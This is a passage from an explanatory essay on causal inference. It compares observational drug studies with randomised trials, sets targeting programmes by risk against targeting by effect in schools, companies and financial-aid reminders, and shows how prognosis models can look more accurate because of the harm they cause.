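4. They used more than 100 earlier characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of getting one drug and not the other, then matched patients whose probabilities were within 1% of each other. Before comparing any outcomes, they checked that the matched groups were similar and large enough.
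5. They published the full plan on a public register of trials.
6. They compared the outcomes in the two groups while patients kept taking their drug, and set the result beside the trial's.

The result is usually a hazard ratio, the rate of the outcome on one drug divided by the rate on the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The emulation of CAROLINA gave 0.91 and the trial gave 0.98, and neither differed significantly from 1. The researchers finished the emulation before the trial reported, so they could not have adjusted it to match. They did the same for PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, and got 1.35 against the trial's 1.28. That agreement is weaker evidence because the trial was so small that its result was compatible with any ratio from 0.59 to 2.79.

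Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. In 66% of cases, the estimate from claims fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. For the 16 trials whose design the researchers were able to copy most closely, the correlation was 0.93, and 88% of the estimates fell inside the interval. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53, and 50% of the estimates fell inside.

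These figures come from favourable conditions. The team chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, and it decided what counted as a close copy after finishing the emulations. The overall correlation also depends heavily on a few trials with unusual results. Removing one or two of them gives values between 0.44 and 0.86.

The unadjusted estimates come from the same carefully selected patients, before the researchers matched them on their characteristics. Comparing the estimates from before and after matching shows how much the matching changed the results.

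| Trial | Randomised result | Claims, after matching | Claims, before matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug, heart disease) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| HORIZON (osteoporosis drug, fractures) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes drug, heart disease) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| IMPACT (inhalers, lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

Before matching, the osteoporosis drug seemed useless or slightly harmful, probably because doctors gave it to patients whose bones were already weak. Matching recovered most of the benefit. Of the 30 trials with a combined estimate, matching brought the observational result closer to the trial's in 21 and moved it further away in eight.

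The SAVOR-TIMI trial compared a diabetes drug with a placebo and found no effect on heart disease. Doctors do not prescribe placebos, so researchers trying to reproduce the result from insurance claims had to compare the drug with other diabetes drugs that should not affect heart disease. The drugs they chose belonged to an older and much cheaper class, so the patients taking them were probably poorer on average. Claims contain little information about income, and the researchers had expected this to bias the result. In their analysis, the new drug appeared to reduce heart disease by 19%.

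IMPACT is the clearest failure, because the trial found a significant benefit and the emulation found significant harm. The trial compared a three-drug inhaler with two-drug inhalers for chronic lung disease, and patients had to stop their existing treatment when they joined. Presenters at Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) described such a design as a "take-away-what-works" trial, and said that 38% of the participants in one had already been on three drugs. Any of those patients randomised to two drugs lost a medicine that may have been helping them. Doctors in ordinary practice would seldom do this, so the claims data could not reproduce the comparison. Confounding may also have contributed, since doctors tend to give three drugs to sicker patients and matching moved the estimate only part of the way towards the trial's.

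### Why the drug studies came closer

The number of variables in a study is a poor guide to how much confounding remains. Facebook's analysts had more information about each person than the drug researchers did, but their 5,000 features covered users' general characteristics better than the reasons an advert reached one of them on a particular evening. Insurance claims include much of what leads a doctor to choose a drug, such as the patient's age, earlier diagnoses and other prescriptions. However, SAVOR-TIMI shows that one missing factor, such as income, can matter even after matching on more than 100 others.

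The drug studies also had a better comparison group. In CAROLINA, every patient had diabetes, had seen a doctor and was starting a new drug. Patients prescribed linagliptin differ much less from those prescribed glimepiride than treated patients differ from untreated ones. *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence Studies*, which covers the project's first ten emulations, concludes that comparing drugs with similar uses makes the estimates more valid. People who had not seen a Facebook advert were much less similar to those who had. The advertising trials had a comparable control group, because those users were also online when the advert won its auction but saw the runner-up instead.

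Another advantage was a clear starting point for follow-up. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive a diagnosis, and doctors plan to give 500 of them a useless drug six months later. Every six months, 10% of the surviving patients die, whatever they take, so 50 in each group of 500 die before the drug is given. An analyst who measures survival from diagnosis and classes patients by whether they ever took the drug will count the 50 who died waiting for it as untreated.

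Of the 450 patients who lived to take the drug, 45 die in the next six months, which is 10%. The untreated group now has 550 people and 145 deaths, or 26%. The drug appears to prevent more than half of deaths, although the death rate over the year is 19% with or without it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because nobody in the treated group could have died before starting the drug. Adjusting for age or severity would not remove it, since the two groups were identical at diagnosis. Researchers can remove it by starting follow-up on the day each patient takes a first dose and comparing these patients with people starting another drug.

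Mistakes in setting a study's starting point can reverse its result. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study of when patients with kidney failure should start dialysis. An emulation with a proper starting point gave ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the IDEAL trial, while conventional analyses of the same question reversed the association. The paper also cites a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies.

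The Facebook comparison had a related weakness. It classed users as exposed or unexposed by what happened over the whole campaign, and there was no date on which an unexposed user "started" not seeing the advert. The drug project could not use the true starting date for three trials, in which patients began taking drugs to prevent blood clots while still in hospital. Claims do not record drugs given there, so the researchers had to begin with the first prescription after discharge. They missed the early benefit and left out patients who had died in hospital, which made the drugs look less effective than in the trials.

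### Wider comparisons

RCT-DUPLICATE covered a small set of trials that suited the method. Wang, Tang and colleagues, a separate group based mainly at King's College London, collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial more closely. On average across all pairs, the emulations gave ratios only 3% lower than the trials did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

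That average is of limited use to someone deciding about one drug, because in 41% of the pairs the emulation's estimate was at least 20% away from the trial's. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an older analysis of 29 reviews, looked at drug research more generally. It also found that observational studies and trials agreed on average, but 43% of the comparisons showed what the researchers classed as extreme differences. In about 18%, the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

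Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreements arise because the emulation and the trial differ in design, and that observational methods are not inherently unreliable. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, by Heyard and colleagues, supports them by tracing much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE to treatment that began in hospital, existing drugs that patients had to stop, and benefits that took a long time to appear. But in the larger collection, the best combination of design features accounted for only about 10% of the variation in disagreement. Chance explains some of the rest, and confounding may too.

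Hindsight is another concern, because nearly all of the 106 emulations came after the trial had published its result, and only 35% of the studies had a publicly available plan. Researchers who know a trial's result can adjust their choices until they match it, or leave a failed attempt unpublished. Hemkens and colleagues examined 16 observational estimates published before the corresponding trials and found that the estimates markedly exaggerated the treatments' effects on mortality. Those studies did not use target trial emulation, so the better results since then could come from better methods, hindsight or both. More predictions made before the trial's result is known, like the one for CAROLINA, would help to separate these explanations.

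Operators usually use records because they have no trial to compare them with. One partial check is to estimate an effect that is already known. For example, a drug for blood clots should not affect pneumonia, so if patients taking it seem to get less pneumonia, they were probably healthier to begin with. Wang and Schneeweiss tried 35 such checks, and 83% gave the expected result. But five of the six emulations that failed a check still agreed well with their trials, and four of the five emulations whose results were furthest from their trials had passed, including the emulation of IMPACT.

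## Why high-risk students and customers may gain little from help

A trial can show that a programme works on average, but an organisation that can't help everyone still has to choose whom to help. Many choose the people most likely to have the bad outcome, who appear to need help most. Schools give extra attention to pupils with a high predicted risk of dropping out, and companies make special offers to the customers most likely to cancel. But the benefit of helping someone depends on how much the help would change their outcome, and their predicted risk shows only what is likely to happen without it.

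### Two ways to fill a hundred places

Let Y be 1 if a student stays in college and 0 if the student drops out. Y(0) is the outcome without the programme, Y(1) is the outcome with it, and X is what the college knows about the student. A college that targets by risk looks at E[Y(0) | X], the student's chance of staying without the programme, and gives places to the students with the lowest chance. A college that targets by effect looks at

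E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

which is the average difference the programme makes to students with characteristics X. It gives places to the students for whom this difference is largest.

Suppose a college has 100 places on a mentoring programme and two groups of 100 students who could fill them.

| | Dropout risk without mentoring | Dropout risk with mentoring | Dropouts prevented if the group gets all 100 places |
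|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Group B | 40% | 25% | 15 |

If the college targets by risk, it gives every place to group A and prevents two dropouts. It would prevent 15 by targeting by effect, which gives the places to group B. Perhaps most students in group A leave because they have to work full time, which a weekly meeting with a mentor would not change. The predictor predicted both groups' risk correctly, so a more accurate one would not help the college choose better.

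Risk limits how much help can achieve. Mentoring could prevent at most 40 dropouts in group B, because only 40 of those students would have left without it, whereas in group A it could in principle prevent 80. A low risk is therefore a good reason to expect little benefit, but a high risk only means that a large benefit is possible.

Many organisations have no estimate of the risk people would face without help. Liu and colleagues found that predictors are more often trained on all past cases, whatever help those people received. Such a predictor may rate students as low-risk only because an earlier programme helped similar students, as probably happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

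### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

By 2015, more than half of American public schools had a system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it estimates the probability that each pupil in grades five to eight will finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and school size. It labels about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but lets each school decide what help to give, such as tutoring or counselling.

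*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) examined the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The system was good at ranking pupils by risk, with an AUC of 0.80, but the state had built it to raise the graduation rate.

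The system gave the high-risk label to pupils who were already more likely to drop out, so comparing them with other pupils would not show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the label. The system adds a margin of error, almost always about 0.03, to each pupil's predicted probability of graduating, and labels the pupil high risk if the total is below 0.785. With a margin of 0.03, a pupil with a predicted probability of 0.754 is high risk, while one with 0.756 is moderate risk. These two pupils are almost equally likely to graduate, and which of them gets the high-risk label is close to chance.

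If graduation rates would otherwise change smoothly with the score, a sudden jump at the cut-off must come from the label. The researchers took the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitted a separate straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate label appeared to raise it by 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1). An effect of five points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

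Even a precise estimate would not have tested the assumption behind targeting by risk. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of design measures a label's effect only at the threshold. Pupils with a predicted probability of 0.3 are much higher on the list than those just under the cut-off, and may gain either more or less from the school's help. The estimate also combines several steps, because staff have to look at the label, act on it and give help that works. If the true effect is close to zero, Wisconsin would need to know which step failed before it could fix the problem.

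Randomised trials of similar systems have had mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues cite one with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the whole programme, so the average result does not show whether the students at highest risk gained the most.

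Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained a second model using only facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of pupils this model rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of those rated most at risk by a model that also used facts about each pupil. They argue that help that raised the graduation rate by five percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, because neither group's rate is close to 100%. Perdomo told the news site The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would also be easier to act on. For example, a state can reduce class sizes for a struggling school but not for one pupil.

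This argument also assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear differences between groups of pupils in the label's effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule such differences out. The pupils chosen by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, and the researchers suggest that they might respond better to help because they were closer to graduating.

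### Customers who are about to leave

Companies can study this question more easily because they can run experiments on their own customers. They usually predict which customers are most likely to leave and send them a special offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether these were the right customers to choose. She compared customers who received a retention campaign with customers who did not, to estimate how much the campaign changed the behaviour of different kinds of customer.

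The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best targets, because almost none of them were among the customers most sensitive to the campaign. Ascarza estimated that if the two companies had spent the same budget on the most sensitive customers, they would have reduced churn, the rate at which customers leave, by an additional 5% and 8%. These figures come from re-analysing the experiments, so a company that chose its targets this way might see a different gain.

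One plausible reason is that a customer who has already decided to join a competitor will ignore a small discount, while someone who is still undecided may accept it. Campaigns can also drive customers away. In a large field experiment, a company advised some customers to switch to cheaper plans. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who got this advice left, compared with 6% of those who did not get it. The researchers suggested that the advice had drawn customers' attention to their past usage and made them more willing to change plans in general. Some customers might have stayed if the company had not contacted them, and a customer's risk of leaving does not show whether contact will make them leave.

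Responsive customers are harder to find than at-risk ones, because responsiveness may not show up in a customer's age or spending. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) studied how companies could learn about responsiveness from repeated experiments. About 80% of the gains in their study came from customers' underlying responsiveness, and the rest came from characteristics the company could observe. A company with customer records but no experiments would probably miss most of those gains.

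### Reminders to renew financial aid

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural research organisation ideas42 tested whether extra reminders would help community-college students renew by the June deadline. They randomly chose which students would get the texts and emails, one of which warned that students who did not renew would probably pay more for college. In 2017, half of the 25,167 students in the experiment got the reminders, which raised the share who renewed on time from 37% to 43%. In 2018, with 40,638 students, the share rose from 38% to 50%.

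Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked which students the colleges should have chosen in 2017 if they could have reminded only half of them. Because reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could test rules that nobody had used. About half of the students any rule selects did receive reminders, and about half of the rest did not. The renewal rates of these two groups show roughly what would have happened if the colleges had followed the rule. To keep the test fair, the researchers built each rule using some of the students and tested it on others.

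To target by risk, they predicted each student's chance of renewing without a reminder and chose the half with the lowest chance. To target by effect, they used a causal forest, which builds thousands of decision trees. Each tree divides students by characteristics such as age and grades so that the effect of the reminders differs as much as possible between branches. The method estimates the effect for a particular student by comparing reminded and unreminded students who often end up on the same branch as that student.

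| Students who get the reminders | Share of the benefit from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to renew | Less than a third |
| A random half | A half |
| The half with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Targeting the half of students least likely to renew did worse than choosing students at random. It would have raised on-time renewal from 36.5% to about 38.5%, while targeting with the causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%. The half most likely to renew anyway must have accounted for more than two-thirds of the benefit of reminding everyone. Athey and colleagues think a text message works best on people who are already close to applying. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out also responded less, and many of them may not have planned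 to return.

Before the experiment, a college could have made a reasonable case for choosing either half. The students least likely to renew had the most room to improve, while the others may have needed only a little encouragement. The college could not have settled this from historical records, because nobody in them had received the new reminders.

The simpler model in the last row makes use of the risk prediction in a different way. It assumes that

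log-odds of renewing = α(x) + βt

where t is 1 for a student who gets reminders and 0 otherwise. The term α(x) is the student's log-odds of renewing without reminders, which an ordinary predictor can estimate. The effect β is the same for everyone, so the experiment has to supply only one number for it. A fixed change in log-odds has the largest effect on a probability near 50%. If β were 0.25, for example, a reminder would raise a 5% chance of renewing to 6.3%, a 50% chance to 56.2% and a 95% chance to 96.1%. The model therefore put students with a middling chance of renewing first and those with the lowest chance last.

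The uncertainty ranges for the two effect-based rules overlap (60–77% of the benefit for the causal forest and 67–84% for the simpler model), so their ranking is less certain than their advantage over risk targeting. Athey and colleagues also warn that the pattern may differ for other programmes. A reminder is minimal help, and a student who is unlikely to respond to a text might still benefit a lot from an hour with an adviser.

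### The case for targeting by risk

Risk is much easier to estimate than effects. Suppose a college runs a trial with two groups of 1,000 students, helps half of each group, and sees dropout rates of around 40%. It could estimate each group's baseline risk from the 500 unhelped students to within about 4 percentage points. The effect of help in a group is the difference between two such rates, so its margin of error is about 6 points. To find out which group benefits more, the college has to compare two effects, which raises the margin to nearly 9 points. In the 2017 experiment, students whom the causal forest predicted would benefit more had effects only about three to five points larger than the rest.

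With differences this small, a model's predictions can easily reflect chance variation rather than real differences in effects. To check for this, Athey and colleagues compared the differences their forest predicted with those observed in students it had not been trained on. The observed differences were typically only 55–79% as large. In their simulations, a causal forest gave the best results when effects varied widely between people, while the simpler model did better when effects varied less or the sample was small.

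A new programme also has not been tested in a trial, while most schools have years of dropout records. Estimating effects from ordinary records requires strong assumptions, as the studies of adverts and drugs showed. But a precise estimate of risk helps with targeting only if risk is related to benefit. In the financial-aid experiment, the causal forest's noisy estimates of effects led to much better choices than the more reliable predictions of risk.

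Sometimes benefit does rise with risk. If mentoring prevented a quarter of dropouts in every group, it would prevent 20 in group A and 10 in group B, and targeting by risk would be correct. Benefit also rises with risk in the blood-pressure model of Sperrin and colleagues, where lowering blood pressure by 20 points cuts everyone's hazard by about 39%. This would reduce a ten-year risk of 5% by about 2 percentage points and a risk of 30% by about 10.

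Liu and colleagues describe a weaker relationship between risk and benefit in Cook County, Illinois, where judges received recommendations for supervised release based on risk scores. Supervision seemed to prevent missed court dates slightly more effectively among higher-risk defendants. However, the estimated effects were larger on average for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants with similar risk. A single risk cut-off would therefore place some people under supervision that did little for them and miss others whom it would have affected more. Liu and colleagues say their estimates, which come from court records, are not sufficient to recommend a particular policy.

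Another of their examples comes from American unemployment offices, which gave claimants a score from 1 to 20 based on how long they were likely to remain on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Black and colleagues studied this system in 2003 using a better prediction model than other states had. They found that how long people were likely to stay on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them, so the improved predictions were not a better guide to who should attend.

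A college might also defend giving priority to high-risk students on grounds of fairness, believing that it owes most to the students in the worst position even if it can do less for them. In the mentoring example, it would have to consider preventing one dropout in group A at least as important as preventing seven and a half in group B. Some people may accept that trade-off, but a college that looks only at risk scores will not know that it is making it.

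The scores must also identify the worst-off correctly. In Wisconsin, white pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80% had a predicted chance of around 35%, while non-white pupils with the same real chance had a predicted chance of around 60%. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

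### Choosing a rule, or changing the programme

The two rules select the same people when help works for nearly everyone who needs it. If a programme reduced every student's dropout risk to zero, each student's benefit would equal their initial risk, so ranking students by risk would also rank them by effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that some programmes to prevent homelessness may be nearly this effective. In Los Angeles County, researchers have used public-service records to predict who will become homeless, so that the county can offer those people a large cash payment. Predicting who would otherwise lose their home is enough to decide whom to pay, just as predicting rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, but only if the county already knows that the money almost always keeps people housed.

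When places are scarce and effects vary, targeting by effect produces the most improvement on average. An organisation with that goal is justified in targeting this way if it has a trial, or records good enough to substitute for one. If it has neither, it can target by risk while running a small trial among people near the cut-off, or among everyone if there is no strong reason to prioritise some people. With Athey and colleagues' simpler model, even a single estimate of the average effect can improve on targeting by risk alone, if the model's assumption about how effects vary with risk is roughly right.

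Raji and colleagues argue that organisations should discuss this choice openly, because they can easily make it by accident when they adopt an existing tool. Many American cities used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get housing support first. It assesses how vulnerable people are without that support, so cities that used it were targeting by risk. They adopted it after the federal government required them to use some standard assessment, although its developers never had the resources to validate it widely.

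Raji and colleagues warn that if the two rules select very different people, the programme may not work for those in most need. The college with 100 mentoring places could give them to group B and look for something that would help group A more, such as a grant that lets students work fewer hours. Raji and colleagues also suggest that organisations consider helping everyone. Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders put any students off renewing, and texts cost very little, so a college would usually do better to remind all its students than to spend money working out which half to remind.

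Programmes that require staff and buildings are harder to expand. In Wisconsin, five of more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of their pupils qualify for free or reduced-price school meals. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the state most needs help that reliably works, and that finding the pupils who need help is no longer the main difficulty.

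## A prognosis model whose harm makes it look accurate

Schools and companies that target by risk usually help the people with the worst prospects, but doctors sometimes do the opposite. When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, they may reserve it for patients who are likely to do well and spare the others a burden that seems pointless. Suppose doctors start using a prediction model to make that choice, and it predicts a low chance of survival for some patients whom the treatment would have kept alive. Those patients go untreated and die, and the model looks more accurate because their deaths match its predictions.

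In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that the harm a prognosis model causes can make it look accurate, and they set out the conditions under which this happens. Their theoretical result rests on a hypothetical clinical example, proofs and simulations, not patient data.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

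In the paper's example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer because of the side effects, so it decides to keep the therapy for the patients likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. Researchers use the centre's past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But they are the patients who benefited from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. In the example, the therapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

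Suppose the centre sees 100 patients of each kind. The model predicts that each kind will survive at the rate in the old records, and doctors stop treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%.

| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Model's prediction | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fast-growing tumours | 40 | 40% | 10 |
| 100 slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70% | 70 |
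| All 200 patients | 110 | | 80 |

The new rule causes 30 more deaths. If the centre had instead stopped treating the patients with slow-growing tumours, 110 people would still have survived and 100 would have avoided the side effects. Nobody could have learned this from the old records, because every patient in them had received radiotherapy.

The model returns only two values, and van Amsterdam and colleagues show in a 2023 preprint of the paper that its AUC, the measure of how well it ranks patients, then reduces to

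AUC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

In this example, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the higher prediction, and specificity is the share of those who died who had the lower one. When the centre treated everyone, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 60 of the 90 patients who died had fast-growing ones:

½ (70/110 + 60/90) = 0.65

Under the new rule, there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths:

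½ (70/80 + 90/120) = 0.81

When everyone got radiotherapy, 40 patients survived despite the lower prediction, and they counted as mistakes by the model. Without radiotherapy, only 10 patients with that prediction survive, so the model appears to make fewer mistakes.

### When harm and a higher AUC go together

The proofs cover a simple setting. A feature X divides patients into two groups, and the treatment and outcome are both binary. Before adopting the model, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats patients whose predicted probability f(x) is above a threshold λ, which includes one group and not the other. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

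Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has a worse expected outcome under the new rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The tumour model is both harmful and self-fulfilling, since survival in one group fell from 40% to 10% while the AUC rose.

Because the old rule was the same for everyone, the model changes the treatment of only one group. It is harmful exactly when it takes away a treatment that helped that group or introduces one that hurts it. The average outcome then gets worse too, because the other group's outcomes do not change. This condition does not depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC in the original records, or at ten other hospitals, does not guarantee that using the model will help patients.

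The condition for a self-fulfilling model depends on whom the rule selects. Suppose doctors treat only the group with better survival prospects, as in the tumour example, and the treatment does not reduce survival in either group. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the worse prospects loses a treatment that helped it or made no difference. If the hospital used to treat no one, the group with the better prospects gains such a treatment. Either way, the gap in survival between the groups widens or stays the same, so the AUC cannot fall. (The proof also assumes that survival is neither certain nor impossible in either group.)

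A rising AUC can therefore accompany harm or benefit:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

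The tumour example can also be reversed, so that a model looks less accurate because it helps patients. Imagine a hospital that gives no one radiotherapy, where 10 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive and 70 of 100 with slow-growing ones do. A model reports these rates, and doctors start giving radiotherapy to everyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Now 40 patients with fast-growing tumours survive, 30 more than before, but the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.65. An auditor who looked only at the AUC might recommend switching the model off.

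Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between the groups. Harmful, self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme values of either, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations make the problem plausible but do not show how often it occurs. Hospitals usually treat some patients of each kind, and their models use many features. The proofs do not cover those conditions, so the table is a rough guide at best. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation.

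### What a calibration check would find

The tumour model's calibration does fail. It predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 10% did. An auditor who compared predicted and observed survival would see that something was wrong, but validation studies assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

The paper's theorem on calibration concerns a model that is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat one group but not the other. It remains calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The reasoning starts from the change in a group's survival rate, which equals

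(new treatment − old treatment) × (survival if treated − survival if untreated)

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if not. For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.30. The model's predictions matched the old survival rates, so any change in survival becomes an error of the same size.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem shows only that deploying such a model has not changed the outcome it predicts. Deployment may still have changed other outcomes that matter to patients. If the centre had used the model to stop treating slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a therapy that did not prolong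 their lives.

Poor calibration after deployment does not prove harm either. In the reversed example, the model predicted 10% survival and 40% survived, because the treatment worked. The direction of the error matters, and a hospital should worry if survival is lower than predicted among patients who have just lost a treatment. But survival would also be lower than predicted if the hospital had started receiving sicker patients. Staff who suspect this will probably update the model with recent data, which is the usual advice when performance changes.

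### Retraining on the new records

Suppose the centre retrains its model on patients seen since the rule changed. The new model gives 10% for fast-growing tumours and 70% for slow-growing ones. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.81. Doctors continue to withhold radiotherapy from the same patients, so the model's predictions will also match the next set of records. Retraining has removed the calibration error, which was a visible sign of the 30 deaths.

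An analyst who went back to the old records would find that 40% of these patients used to survive. The new records alone contain no one with a fast-growing tumour who had radiotherapy, so they cannot show that it works. Retraining also makes the mistake harder to reverse. If the centre lowered its threshold to 35%, these patients would get radiotherapy again under the original model, which predicts 40% survival, but not under the retrained model, which predicts 10%.

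*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. The treatment may have improved since then, but the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives ECMO to anyone in this group.

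Retraining can also be harmful when a model has helped patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, which prevent the drop, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A version retrained on those outcomes could rate such patients as low-risk, much as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma, and the warnings that had protected them would stop.

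### Evidence from cardiac arrest

There does not seem to be a well-established case of a deployed prediction model harming patients in this way. This is only weak reassurance, because a hospital that monitored only discrimination would not notice the harm. The closest clinical evidence concerns doctors' prognoses for patients who remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest. If doctors and relatives withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies and the prognosis appears to have been right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if the prognosis was wrong, doctors cannot learn from the error. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* adds that this bias typically makes prognostic tests look better than they are.

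*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* tries to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients, 1,431 died after doctors had limited or withdrawn life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed those cases and believed 913 of the patients had had some chance of recovery. That chance may have been very small for many of them, and nobody can check the experts' opinions against what would have happened.

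Evidence from patients who stayed on life support is more direct but mixed. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal so that they could donate organs. In *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, by contrast, doctors kept treating some patients despite poor test results, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries. Those doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days before deciding, so their result provides little evidence about decisions made in the first day or two.

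Prediction models trained on these records can have the same problem. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have regained consciousness, because doctors ended their treatment or they died of another complication. Researchers have often counted all such patients as having poor outcomes. A model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment, so a hospital that used it to decide when to stop would repeat its earlier decisions.

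Shen and colleagues instead compared several models' predictions for these patients with experts' estimates. Models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for those whose outcomes were unknown. Making their own model agree more closely with the experts generally reduced its accuracy on the known outcomes. A hospital that chose the model with the best measured accuracy could therefore choose one that was too pessimistic about the patients whose treatment was in question. But the experts may be wrong too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a model is right.

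### Testing the model as a treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or wards get the model, much as Cooper and colleagues suggested for pneumonia. If two similar groups of hospitals each had 200 of the cancer patients, 80 would survive where doctors used the model and 110 where they did not. The researchers would see the harm without needing to know about tumour growth. Randomising doctors or wards rather than individual patients also makes it less likely that doctors will apply what they learned from the model's predictions to patients in the comparison group.

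A hospital without a trial could compare survival before and after it adopted the model. It would see the same fall from 110 to 80, but new drugs, staff changes or a different mix of patients could also change survival. It should also look separately at the patients whose treatment changed. If patients with fast-growing tumours made up 5% of cases, a 30-point fall in their survival rate would lower the overall rate by 1.5 points, which is easy to miss.

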